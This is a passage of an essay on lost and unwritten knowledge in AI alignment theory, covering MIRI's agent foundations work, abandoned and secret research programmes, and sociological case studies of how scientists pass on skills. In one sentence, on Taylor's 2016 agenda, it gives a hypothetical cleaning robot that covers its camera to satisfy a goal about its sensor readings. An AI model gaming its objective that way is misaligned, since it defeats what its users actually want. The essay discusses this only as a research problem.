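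In the last theorem of the main text, the agent knows only that its later choices will follow its decision rule, not what they will be. This is much closer to what Demski and colleagues wanted. But the proof requires the agent to estimate the value of its best later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and consider it almost a violation of the principle they set out to respect.

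All three theorems follow from their assumptions. The researchers who proved them like the one with the fewest assumptions least, though a mathematician new to the subject would expect them to like it most.

An outsider can make some progress from a text this frank. An unsigned document, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace the chess-move assumption with an error that shrinks on average as the agent learns. This is weak evidence, since it is unclear whether its author had help from Demski's group or whether anyone has checked the proofs. Still, the document addresses a weakness that Demski and colleagues had described in print and uses their definition of trust without discussion, which is roughly what one would expect a reader of the paper to be able to do.

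The parts of the subject that depend on the old team are harder to learn. Demski and colleagues credit the approach behind their last theorem to Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen, who worked on it during an internship at MIRI, and their plans for a more realistic theory use a construction that Sam Eisenstat had not published. An updateless agent has to weigh every state of belief it might reach, but a full description of a logical inductor's beliefs is too large for the inductor to have assigned it a probability. Eisenstat's construction adds rules for assigning probabilities to statements of that size. Demski and colleagues leave a separate problem open. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it makes little sense for the agent to honour commitments based on them. They call their sketch of the new theory "a very inadequate explanation", partly for lack of space.

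Demski tried to fill the gap by recording most of his group's meetings in 2025. He disliked listening to himself and found the editing hard. Two of the videos were online by January 2026, with more to follow, according to *Understanding Trust project update*. He has also said, as a reader of the theorems would hardly guess, that he can imagine researchers completely solving this part of the problem, where AI systems trust themselves and each other, without learning much about when people should trust AI.

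### What insiders forget to mention

Ten years after the obstacle paper, other researchers described similar gaps across the field. In the 2023 dialogue by Ammann and colleagues about pockets of deep expertise, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel complained that many promising young people waste their energy redoing existing work. The participant mattmacdermott knew of no good introduction for academics that made a common-sense case for studying agency to reduce AI risk.

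The same participant worried about experts arriving from other disciplines. Thinking the subject through alone, they could miss a point that people in alignment constantly repeat, for example that a trained system's goal need not be the signal it was trained on, and build a whole research programme on the mistake. An inexperienced researcher who had read the forums would spot the mistake at once, so mattmacdermott suggested sending junior alignment researchers to assist senior scientists elsewhere. Most of this knowledge is what Collins calls relational, meaning that insiders leave it out because everyone they talk to already has it.

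Nora Ammann saw a different failure, in which people become absorbed in "the puzzles of agency" and lose the connection with AI risk. Papers on the successor problem make this easy. A good mathematician could spend years improving theorems about updateless agents without noticing that the improvements no longer helped anyone judge whether to trust a machine.

Alex Altair's 2025 essay, whose full title describes agent foundations as "not really math, not really science", helps explain why this connection is hard to write down. Altair thinks the field already has enough information about agents but does not understand it. In the theory of computation, somebody needed enough experience of the world to think of a computing machine, but could then work out a great deal without experiments. If Altair is right, the difficult step is noticing which concept to make precise, before there is anything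 to prove.

### Legible and illegible problems

Written explanations may also fail to reach the people who decide what gets built. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai sorts problems by how well company leaders and policymakers understand them. These decision-makers are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see that a legible problem is unsolved, but they may well deploy it despite an illegible one, because that problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai treats the two categories as a simplification of a spectrum.

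Dai concludes that research on highly legible problems has little value and may do harm. Dai reasons that leaders would wait for these problems to be solved before deploying, so solving them mainly brings deployment forward while the illegible problems remain. This assumes that leaders are willing to wait, which competition between companies makes doubtful. If they would deploy anyway, solving a legible problem does reduce the danger.

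The argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* had itself been unwritten knowledge. One commenter called it a common crux that people seldom stated, and Dai was surprised that no one had written up something so simple by such a late date. Once written down, it spread easily, and within about six weeks Arb Research's 2025 review and several forum posts had linked to it.

Most of Dai's own problems have not spread like that. Dai collected them a few days later in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* and felt "some hopelessness" about getting them all across to the relevant people, even with the greatest plausible effort. Perhaps future AI advisers would understand them, but many of the problems are philosophical, and Dai thinks whether AI will be good at philosophy is another question that most people overlook.

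A problem can therefore be explicit, meaning that a patient reader could learn it from the papers, and still be illegible to an executive with a product to release. This is probably true of the successor problem. When a group that understands such a problem disbands, its papers remain, but there may be nobody left whose job is to keep explaining the problem to people who are reluctant to read them.

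### Intuitions that nobody can explain

The critic who attacked Altair's essay found virtually every attempt on the forum to explain agent foundations unsatisfying, and was inclined to blame the topic more than the writers. Perhaps the insights are real but hard to explain. But if capable people have tried for ten years to convey an intuition and failed, there may be no insight to convey.

The critic had grounds for taking this seriously. Mathematics makes an argument feel rigorous even when its definitions don't fit anything, and people remember the elegant theories that proved useful but forget the many more that didn't. Somewhat agent-like AI models are also available now, and experiments on them are cheap. The critic saw no reason to rely on a theory of agents for the first really dangerous system if it couldn't explain anything about those models or about people.

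Much of what the successor papers omit turned out to be easy to explain, so it isn't tacit knowledge. Demski explained in a few sentences why reflective oracles don't help, and anyone can judge whether the reason is a good one. The sense of which idea to try next is the part that remains tacit.

Two of Demski's four mentees became his co-authors, which suggests that this sense can be taught. Successful teaching shows that there is something to pass on, but what is taught may still be wrong, as it is when astrologers train apprentices.

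Some of these intuitions were guesses about mathematics that proofs have since tested. Armstrong suggested in 2013 that probabilistic agents could get around Löb's theorem, and for about fifteen years researchers believed that updateless agents would not want to rewrite themselves. Both guesses came before the proofs, and both have held up in part. The button example shows a case where the belief about updateless agents fails, and Dai found that kind of failure in 2010, within about a year of proposing updateless decision theory. People with no insight would probably have done worse, but a fair count would have to include the guesses that failed, and nobody has published such a count.

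The reply works for intuitions about what is provable, but not for intuitions about what matters, such as the belief that a theory of trust between idealised agents will one day help people decide whether to trust a real AI. No proof can test that belief, and Demski himself says that the theorems are far from offering significant practical advice. When a reader asked which kind of skill his agenda most needed, he answered that newcomers could treat several of its subgoals as ordinary mathematical problems, but that new theorems about trust would take new ideas, which require philosophical skill. The critic doubts that very skill, and so far almost all the evidence for it comes from people who believe they have it.

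## Judgment about dead ends

Few theory groups keep a list of their failed guesses, so these usually can't be counted. Often, only a group's members remember its dead ends, the lines of research they judged not worth continuing.

One reason is that researchers get little credit for reporting failure. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now slightly less so. Such insights usually sound obvious once stated. Soares apologised that his own academic papers did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he had been confused about. If even this kind of progress is hard to publish, a paper reporting that its authors are still confused has less chance.

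Researchers also often drop an approach without deciding that it has failed. They find other things more interesting for a few months and don't go back. Even when they decide it has failed, they may not know why. If the group is closing, as MIRI's agent foundations team did in 2024, its members have to look for funding, and an account of old failures is unlikely to attract much.

### An abandoned agenda with published reasons

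In 2016, Jessica Taylor and other MIRI researchers drew up an agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", on how people could safely use very capable AI systems that worked much like the machine-learning systems of the time. The agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) sets out eight problems. One, inductive ambiguity identification, is to get a system to detect when its training examples fit more than one reading of what its users want. Another is to give a system goals about the world rather than about its own sensor readings, so that a cleaning robot can't satisfy its goal by covering its camera. Others are to limit a system's side effects and to get it to pursue a goal without going to extremes.

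By 2017 Taylor had stopped working on the agenda and explained why in a forum post, which gave a personal view and not MIRI's position. Taylor had developed concrete ideas about ambiguity with a colleague's help and posted several of them, but now thought, without being highly confident, that this line of work was a dead end. Taylor wasn't sure that the problem of goals about the world had a recognisable mathematical statement, so a theorist would have no clear way to tell when they had solved it. The researchers understood many of the other problems slightly better than before, but still too vaguely to make further progress.

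Taylor thought the main cause was that the problems were very hard, and that the researchers had chosen them in the wrong way. They had picked problems that seemed important and that they had some argument for thinking solvable, typically that present methods were flawed and humans somehow did better. Researchers can't tell from such an argument where to start. With logical induction, by contrast, they could expect from the outset that some method would get the probabilities of mathematical statements right in the limit, and could try to find it. Taylor concluded that researchers should prefer problems they strongly feel are solvable, because even a mistaken feeling is based on a definite model, which the research will test.

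Taylor also corrected a false impression about how much work had gone into the agenda. Taylor was officially its lead but had mostly done other things, such as working on the logical induction paper and thinking about why Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed. Taylor thought this was probably a better use of the time, but that it had made the official story "somewhat misleading". Several of the agenda's eight problems had probably received little attention, so an outsider who knew only that MIRI had announced them and dropped them a year later might wrongly take that as strong evidence against all eight.

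Some of Taylor's reasons have weakened since then. Taylor preferred theory to experiment, and reported that these problems didn't suit a purely theoretical approach. Researchers had no general-purpose AI models to experiment on in 2017, but they can now use such models to test ideas about ambiguity or side effects. Experiments help less with goals about the world until someone says what would count as success. Nine years later, readers can still tell which reasons hold because Taylor gave separate reasons for different problems.

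### A research push that stayed secret

MIRI's larger failure, the engineering-heavy programme it began in 2017, is much harder to learn from. Under a policy announced in 2018, MIRI kept the programme's research private unless someone explicitly decided to release it.

Most of what MIRI has published about the programme's content is in the 2018 update. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had started a predecessor of the work about three years earlier. Their most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method behind modern AI. Gradient descent makes many small changes to a network's numerical settings, each in a direction that reduces the network's errors. It works very well but leaves developers with systems they don't understand. MIRI wanted an equally general method that would produce systems people could understand and direct from the start, though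 it did not expect to match existing methods for speed or efficiency. The researchers also ran experiments on particular alignment problems. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

While working on the new programme, Soares stumbled on a solution to the original version of the successor problem. According to a footnote, a paper would follow "soon. Or, at least, eventually," but MIRI's list of its public work from 2020 doesn't include one. Newcomers who study that problem may therefore be looking for a solution MIRI already found.

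MIRI had serious reasons for secrecy. Soares argued that an insight into aligning AI might also help people build more powerful AI sooner, and that nobody can reliably tell in advance which insights will. Some are like interval arithmetic, which computes upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers and makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster. Others may be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Researchers who worried about this had noticed themselves avoiding certain ideas, and they reported thinking more freely once they knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

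Soares also thought early notes would be of little use to anyone else. Most scientists could skip Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams on electromagnetism and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. MIRI likewise planned to explain its ideas once they were clear, but that plan only covers ideas that succeed. When a project's leaders give up on it, nobody is likely to write the short, clear version, so only the notes are left, and MIRI's notes are private.

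MIRI expected the policy to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to reduce outside criticism. It also acknowledged that other people might waste effort making the same discoveries independently. Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer who worked with MIRI, found that some of his projects wouldn't work in private because they needed "a lot more outside feedback". One former researcher recalled that even inside the institute, staff were not supposed to ask what their colleagues were working on, and had to go to an executive who could connect people with similar projects. Some of those who took part may therefore know only what went wrong in their own part of the work.

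In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was flawed. A successor would want to know which, because trying again makes more sense if the execution was poor than if the theory was flawed. Soares was clearer that they had stopped partly because progress was too slow given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the work, and MIRI kept supporting it on a smaller scale through 2022.

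MIRI has added very little since. The history on its website gives the programme one sentence, describing it only as a new set of "engineering-heavy alignment research directions". In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked which past projects had been justifiable failures. An employee, giving a personal opinion, named a research push "of 2020/2021" and said it had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee concluded that a project needs an owner with a clear vision and that small, clear projects succeed more often than large, vague ones, but apologised that this felt "sort of useless". The dates don't match the programme, which began in 2017 and which its leaders gave up on in 2020, so an outsider can't tell whether the employee meant it or a different project.

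Even someone who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years said they understood its secret period much less well than the rest of its history. They thought MIRI might have been trying to build an aligned AI system outright, but weren't sure.

There is a case for leaving the failure unexplained. If the theory was sound and MIRI lacked the people or skill to make it work, a detailed account might help a company with more engineers to succeed, whatever its purpose. Not knowing why the project failed makes an account more valuable but also more dangerous. A reader of the fundraiser suggested a compromise: publishing how many hours each secret project took, what general kind of project it was and whether it was still going, without describing the ideas. The employee answered that MIRI published no full list of its projects mainly because it wanted donors who would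 trust it to try unusual things without justifying each one, and that secrecy was a lesser reason. So fear of speeding up AI explains only part of the silence, since MIRI also had few donors for whom it wanted to write such an account.

### The cost of repeating hidden failures

The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that can each work on a safe line of research or a risky one. The risky line may lead to a more valuable innovation or to a dead end. Each firm learns of its rival's successes but not of its failures. A firm that reaches the dead end keeps quiet and moves to the safe line, where it gains a head start while its rival keeps working on the risky one.

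The rival may then spend time and money reaching the same dead end. Or it may notice that nobody has announced a success, suspect that the other firm has already failed and switched, and abandon the risky line while it could still have worked. In Akcigit and Liu's model, competition necessarily causes losses of this kind. They also describe a scheme that would give firms a reason to share their findings promptly.

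Alignment groups compete for grants, but they have less reason to want one another to fail because they mostly share a goal. In the model, silence is some evidence of failure because a success would be public. But MIRI was keeping its successes private too, so until December 2020 outsiders could infer very little from its silence.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much time one write-up might save. If N later groups each have probability p of entering a dead end, each group that enters loses c person-months, and a write-up deters a fraction r of those that would have entered, the expected saving is N·p·r·c. With N = 10, p = 0.2, r = 0.5 and c = 12, two groups would have entered and the write-up deters one of them, saving 12 person-months. That easily justifies a write-up that takes a month, but the time saved goes to other groups, not to its author. With N = 2, which may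 be more realistic for a field as small as agent foundations, the expected saving falls to 2.4 person-months.

This calculation assumes the verdict is right. Let q be the probability that the approach would have worked for a group deterred by the write-up, and let B be the value of the result in person-months, minus the time spent on the work. Deterring the group then saves (1 − q)c − qB person-months on average. The write-up does more harm than good if q is above c/(c + B), which is 1 in 11 when B is 120, or ten years of one person's work. Few researchers who abandon an idea are more than 90 percent sure it is hopeless, and Taylor and Soares both said they were unsure.

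### How readers overread *Perceptrons*

Readers took one famous verdict on early neural networks too far. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple network that learns to classify its inputs. In its most basic form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. After each mistake, it adjusts the weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks of this general type cannot do certain tasks that sound easy, however long they train.

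A simple example is the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> and the threshold θ. The network must answer no when both inputs are off, so θ must be at least 0. It must answer yes to either input alone, so w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> must each be greater than θ. But then their sum is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the network wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

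A network with an extra layer can do the task. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third answers yes if the first is active and the second is not. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert doubted that the virtues of the simple perceptron would carry over to larger networks, and called this "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They said that confirming or rejecting that judgment was an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks.

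Many people nevertheless came to regard the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the proofs alone did not settle the matter. Rosenblatt and others already knew that single-layer networks were limited, and had tried without much success to train larger ones. They were also competing for money with researchers who programmed computers to manipulate symbols. As this symbolic approach came to dominate the field, so did the view that Minsky and Papert had refuted neural networks as a whole. A few researchers continued to work on neural networks through the 1970s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers, and today's leading AI systems still depend on it.

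The delay may have done less harm than it seems, because the computers of the 1970s were far too slow for the networks that later succeeded. Discouragingly, people remembered Minsky and Papert's guess as a proof, even though they had labelled it a guess and mentioned the kind of discovery that might overturn it. Soares's verdict could be misremembered in the same way. Anyone who quotes only "largely failed" leaves out that he was describing his own and Yudkowsky's hopes and had not concluded that the theory was wrong.

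### What a later reader needs to know

To work out whether the reasons for an old verdict still hold, a reader needs to know exactly which version of the idea the researchers tried and what it assumed. The proofs in *Perceptrons* covered only some networks, so readers who kept that in mind had no reason to give up on the others. Anyone reassessing a verdict also needs to know what the researchers proved and what they only suspected, because a better tool may overturn a suspicion but not a proof whose assumptions still hold.

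Failure after three years of work by a whole team is much better evidence against an idea than failure after a few weeks of work by someone who was mostly busy with other things. Official descriptions of a project can hide how much work was done, as Taylor's case shows.

Some reasons for stopping have nothing to do with whether an idea is true. Soares and Yudkowsky stopped partly because they expected to run out of time. If governments halted the development of smarter-than-human AI, as MIRI now hopes, work that was too slow in 2020 might be fast enough. A record of a decision to stop should therefore include its date and the forecast behind it. It should also include the views of people who disagreed, such as the researchers who stayed at MIRI to rescue the programme, because they presumably saw a way forward that its leaders did not.

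The most useful detail about a dead end is probably what would make the researchers try again, whether a new training method, a precise statement of the problem or ten more years. It belongs in the same sentence as the verdict, because many people will hear only that sentence, and secondhand.

MIRI could still provide much of this for its 2017 programme without revealing any technical ideas. It could publish how many people worked on the programme and for how long, which of Soares's three explanations he now favours, how far the rescue attempts got, and whether his solution to the successor problem held up. Some of the people who would know left MIRI around the end of 2020.

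## How unwritten knowledge passes between scientists

Even a full write-up of MIRI's 2017 programme might not be enough for researchers outside the group to continue it. Sociologists and historians have studied scientists who tried to learn a method from documents, and most struggled until they met someone who had used it. The best evidence comes from experimental physics, where it is easy to tell whether an apparatus works. Studies of theorists are fewer and harder to interpret.

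### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, after keeping it classified for two years. The equipment was fairly small and cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He asked each laboratory for the names of others, then checked the list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations. He found no more. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America.

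Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. The contact had to be someone who had built the laser. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

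In Physics Today's *Q&A*, he later gave a simple example of what the documents left out. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show distances, so someone working from it would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from the capacitor to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

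Other builders took more care than the laser needed. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape using templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail; both groups' lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

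These results are weaker evidence against writing than they first appear, because some of the physicists did not want readers to succeed. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists at British universities saw the other universities as rivals, and they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else.

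A later article gave much more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from the article, but first phoned its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published before anyone knew whether this laser would work.

Collins also warned that the case probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and much of the skill could be seen in physical objects. Earlier surveys suggested that theorists did not think they learned much outside formal publications. Collins replied that people may not notice where their knowledge comes from. That is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to test on theorists, because a theorist's report of learning nothing from conversation isn't evidence against it.

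### Twenty years of failed measurements

In a second study, some of the crucial details were already in print. A crystal that rings for a long time after someone strikes it has a high quality factor, or Q. If it vibrates f times a second and the vibration takes τ seconds to shrink to about 37 percent of its starting size, then Q = πfτ. From about 1980, physicists at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Nobody elsewhere got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999. These crystals vibrated roughly 40,000 times a second, and at that rate the vibration takes 53 minutes to shrink to 37 percent with the higher Q and less than seven minutes with the lower.

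Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, so groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat a Moscow group's measurement of sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows the Glasgow group. In 1998 the group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The visitor left a piece of sapphire behind. The group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

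The Glasgow physicists still believed the Russian result at that point, though an outsider might have given up on it. They believed it because they had watched their visitor work, and he had correctly predicted whether changes would make a reading better or worse. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after a week and about 90 hours in the laboratory they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

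The difficulty was that the crystal loses energy through whatever holds it up. The Moscow physicist hung it from a very short silk thread, whereas the Glasgow group had used longer piano wire. He used a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time and let him do more of them. When several runs gave the same disappointing figure, the Glasgow group would have accepted it, but he kept making tiny adjustments for days.

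The Moscow group's book, available in English since 1985, had a drawing of a short suspension, but readers could easily take it for a schematic. The book also mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but there was no good way to describe the right amount. In Glasgow, the visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. His hosts copied him and found that only some people had suitable skin.

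Success was possible without personal contact, as an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had reproduced the Russian result independently. But contact gave the Glasgow group confidence as well as technique, and that confidence kept them going through months of failure. Former members of a theory group could also give newcomers who are stuck the confidence to continue. This is riskier in theoretical work, because no measurement will eventually show whether the newcomers were right to trust them.

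Collins proposed, as an improvement that would take little effort, that experimenters report how hard a result had been to get. They might write that it took 17 months and 165 attempts the first time, and that a new sample now takes about seven. A theorist could likewise report how many definitions the group tried before one worked. A reader who fails with two definitions would then know whether that was a bad sign or normal.

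### Why the page falls short

Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists can gain from a visit when they have not gained them from a paper. The list is more practical than his later division into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge because it mostly covers what goes wrong when one person tries to pass knowledge to another. Collins did not apply the list to alignment research, so the counterparts in the last column are inferences.

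| Kind of knowledge | What goes wrong | Likely counterpart in alignment theory (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps a trick secret, or the journal has no room for it | MIRI's private research after 2017, or a theory that its authors only sketch for lack of space |
| Mismatched salience | Each side attends to different details, so one doesn't know what to explain and the other doesn't know what to ask | A newcomer asks whether a theorem about trusting successors is true, while the old team would first ask whether it lets the agent foresee the successor's choices |
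| Ostensive | People can show it but can't describe it adequately | How an experienced researcher attacks a new definition at a whiteboard, and how long they persist before dropping it |
| Unrecognised | The holder does something important without realising that it matters | A group always tries its ideas on the same few puzzles and doesn't notice that this favours some theories over others |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People have an ability but don't know how they exercise it, as when they speak grammatically | A sense that one definition is natural and another is contrived |

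Collins did not think the Russians had passed on any knowledge of the fifth kind, because both groups already shared the general language of physics. Most mathematicians who join a theory group also already know its general language, so the first four kinds probably cause more of the trouble.

Concealed knowledge, mismatched salience and unrecognised knowledge call for different remedies. People who hold concealed knowledge can decide to publish it. For mismatched salience, an interviewer who has worked on the problem will do better than one who hasn't, because they will have got stuck in the relevant places. Unrecognised knowledge is harder to recover, since the person who has it wouldn't think to mention it even in a long and friendly interview. A newcomer to a working group may pick it up without anyone noticing, but newcomers have much less chance to do so after the members disperse.

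### Feynman diagrams

In 1948 Richard Feynman showed other physicists how to use diagrams for calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. The answer to a typical problem is a long sum, and each diagram stands for one term. Its lines represent particles, and the points where they meet represent interactions. Each point contributes a small factor, so diagrams with more points usually add less to the sum. A physicist can start with the simplest diagrams, add more for greater accuracy, and check whether any are missing. The method requires only pencil and paper, so one might expect anyone to be able to learn it from a good journal article.

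In *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), the historian David Kaiser shows that physicists mostly learned to use Feynman diagrams from one another. Feynman's first presentation of the diagrams confused his audience. In 1949, Freeman Dyson published explicit rules for drawing them and turning them into formulas. Even with the rules in print, Dyson coached a group of young researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They took the method to their next jobs and taught it to colleagues and students. Kaiser found hardly anyone who became proficient without such contact.

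The method spread unevenly abroad. Japanese physicists were publishing diagrams by 1949, but Soviet physicists, whom the Cold War largely cut off from Western colleagues, took until about 1952. Besides having more contact with the West, the Japanese could follow Dyson's papers more easily than most because Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and his students had developed an equivalent theory of their own. This fits the general pattern that a paper can be enough for readers who already know nearly everything its author does.

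Physicists also understood the diagrams differently. Feynman thought of them as pictures of particles moving and colliding, whereas Dyson saw them as a bookkeeping aid that followed from quantum field theory. Physics departments adapted them to local problems and taught their students to draw and use them in different ways. In the 1960s Geoffrey Chew, at Berkeley, used them to build a theory he hoped would replace quantum field theory.

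Physicists lost nothing by this, because each group could still check its calculations against experiment. The precedent is less reassuring for agent foundations. If only logicians kept using logical induction, the technique would survive, but anyone later applying it to trust between an AI and its successor would have to work out the connection again.

### Disputes that checking does not settle

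Theorists can also read the same calculation and disagree about whether it is right. The physicist and historian Daniel Kennefick studied one such dispute in *Star Crushing* (2000). In 1995 James Wilson and Grant Mathews reported computer simulations in which two neutron stars, spiralling towards each other, were each crushed into a black hole before they collided. Other theorists calculated that this should not happen. Every calculation relied on approximations, so either side could blame the other's approximations.

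Kennefick used the term "theoreticians' regress" for a problem with checking long calculations. Theorists can't fully check such a calculation line by line, so they judge it partly by whether it gives the right answer. When the right answer is in dispute, they can't use that test and rely instead on how much they trust the people and methods involved, which is knowledge that a published calculation doesn't contain.

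In 1998, Flanagan, who was not on Wilson's team, reported a specific mistake in *Possible explanation for star-crushing effect in binary neutron star simulations*. The team seemed to have confused two definitions of momentum density. They had written down only its three spatial components, which are the same under both definitions. The time component is different, and it affected one of their equations. Flanagan calculated that the mistake would compress the stars by about as much as the simulations had shown.

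Careful checking explained most of the effect without anyone having to decide whom to trust, which counts against a strong reading of Kennefick. But the checking took three years in a field with many capable critics, and some of the effect remained. According to *Are neutron stars crushed?*, Wilson and Mathews corrected the equation and found that the compression shrank about tenfold, but stars close to their maximum mass could still collapse in very tight orbits.

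An older dispute lasted much longer. In 1918, Einstein derived a formula for the energy that moving masses lose as gravitational waves, but his derivation assumed very weak gravity, so it did not cover stars held in orbit by each other's gravity. Theorists argued for decades about whether such stars radiate. Hermann Bondi, for instance, pointed out that orbiting stars are in free fall, so in one sense they are not accelerating and perhaps have no reason to radiate. In 1974, Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar in orbit around another star, and later measurements showed the orbit shrinking as Einstein's formula predicted. The last sceptics stopped objecting in the mid-1980s.

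Kennefick (2014), in *Relativistic Lighthouses*, suggests that the discovery of the binary pulsar revived the argument over gravitational waves before it helped to end it. While few people were involved and nothing observable depended on the answer, they could tolerate disagreement. Once more physicists had a stake in the question, they came under pressure to take sides. If so, disagreements in a field as small as agent foundations might last a very long time. Members of a group may know which published arguments their colleagues privately distrust, and why, but a later reader will see only that nobody refuted them.

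### How a field emptied

In the early 1970s, the mathematician William Thurston proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers that fit together like the pages of a book. Most people left the field within a few years, and Thurston thought he had helped drive them away by solving its problems too quickly. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he recalled mathematicians advising one another not to go into foliations because he was cleaning the subject out, though he did not think it was exhausted. He believed that by 1994 few mathematicians understood foliations as well as specialists had in the 1970s, even though the theorems were in print and parts of the theory were still thriving.

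Thurston partly blamed how he had written. His papers gave his conclusions and the main reasoning, but not the background that he and a few others had absorbed. His occasional hints about how he pictured things, such as describing a quantity as measuring the "helical wobble" of a foliation, mystified most readers. He observed that an expert can often explain a new idea to another expert in minutes, with gestures and sketches, but that the same idea may take an hour to explain in a lecture and days to extract from a paper. The author has to translate a way of thinking into formal steps, which the reader then has to translate back.

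When Thurston moved from foliations to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more effort teaching people how he thought, and he left them theorems to prove. Some colleagues complained that he was slow to publish full proofs, but this time the field grew. The comparison doesn't prove that teaching made the difference, because Thurston was judging his own influence and the second subject may have had more to offer. It does show that publishing correct theorems is not enough to keep expertise alive. Agent foundations has the opposite reputation from foliations, which seemed nearly finished. People avoid agent foundations because they think it will never be finished, and that could drive newcomers away just as effectively.

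### The economists' challenge

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argue that scholars call far too much knowledge tacit. They think most of it is merely costly to write down, and that people will write it down when the benefits exceed the costs. They also describe groups with a "displaced codebook", whose members once learned their methods from texts or agreed on them explicitly, but now know them so well that they never look anything up. A visiting sociologist who sees no manual may wrongly conclude that the group's knowledge can't be written down.

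On this view, people in a small field write little down because the work would serve few readers. Before anyone can write a useful guide, somebody must develop the terms and models it needs. If that takes F months and each document then takes v months, a group that writes n documents spends an average of F/n + v months on each. With F = 12 and v = 1, a single guide takes 13 months of work, but twelve guides take an average of two months each. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why Feynman diagrams ended up in textbooks and then in software, which by the early 2000s could evaluate a thousand simple diagrams in about five minutes. Thousands of physicists wanted to use the diagrams, whereas hardly anyone wants a manual on how MIRI chose its definitions.

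Much of the evidence from alignment research fits this account, since Bensinger and Demski each needed little space to explain reasons that the papers had left out. The laser builders also fit it, since many of them did not want to help their rivals.

Critics answered that writing knowledge down is not enough to pass it on. In *Why All This Fuss about Codified and Tacit Knowledge?* (2002), Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall argued that turning a skill into text usually changes it and leaves part of it out. Paul Nightingale argued in 2003 that a text is useful only to a reader with the background to apply it, and that no text can supply all of that background. Collins had made a similar point in 1974 about the letter x in algebra. It means the same in chalk as in print, but a capital X may mean something else, and the x in the next problem may stand for a different number.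 A teacher could list such rules forever without covering every future case.

Cowan and colleagues can accept much of this. They agree that a text counts as codified only for people who know its code. The remaining dispute is about how newcomers learn the code and whether more writing can replace time spent with people who already know it.

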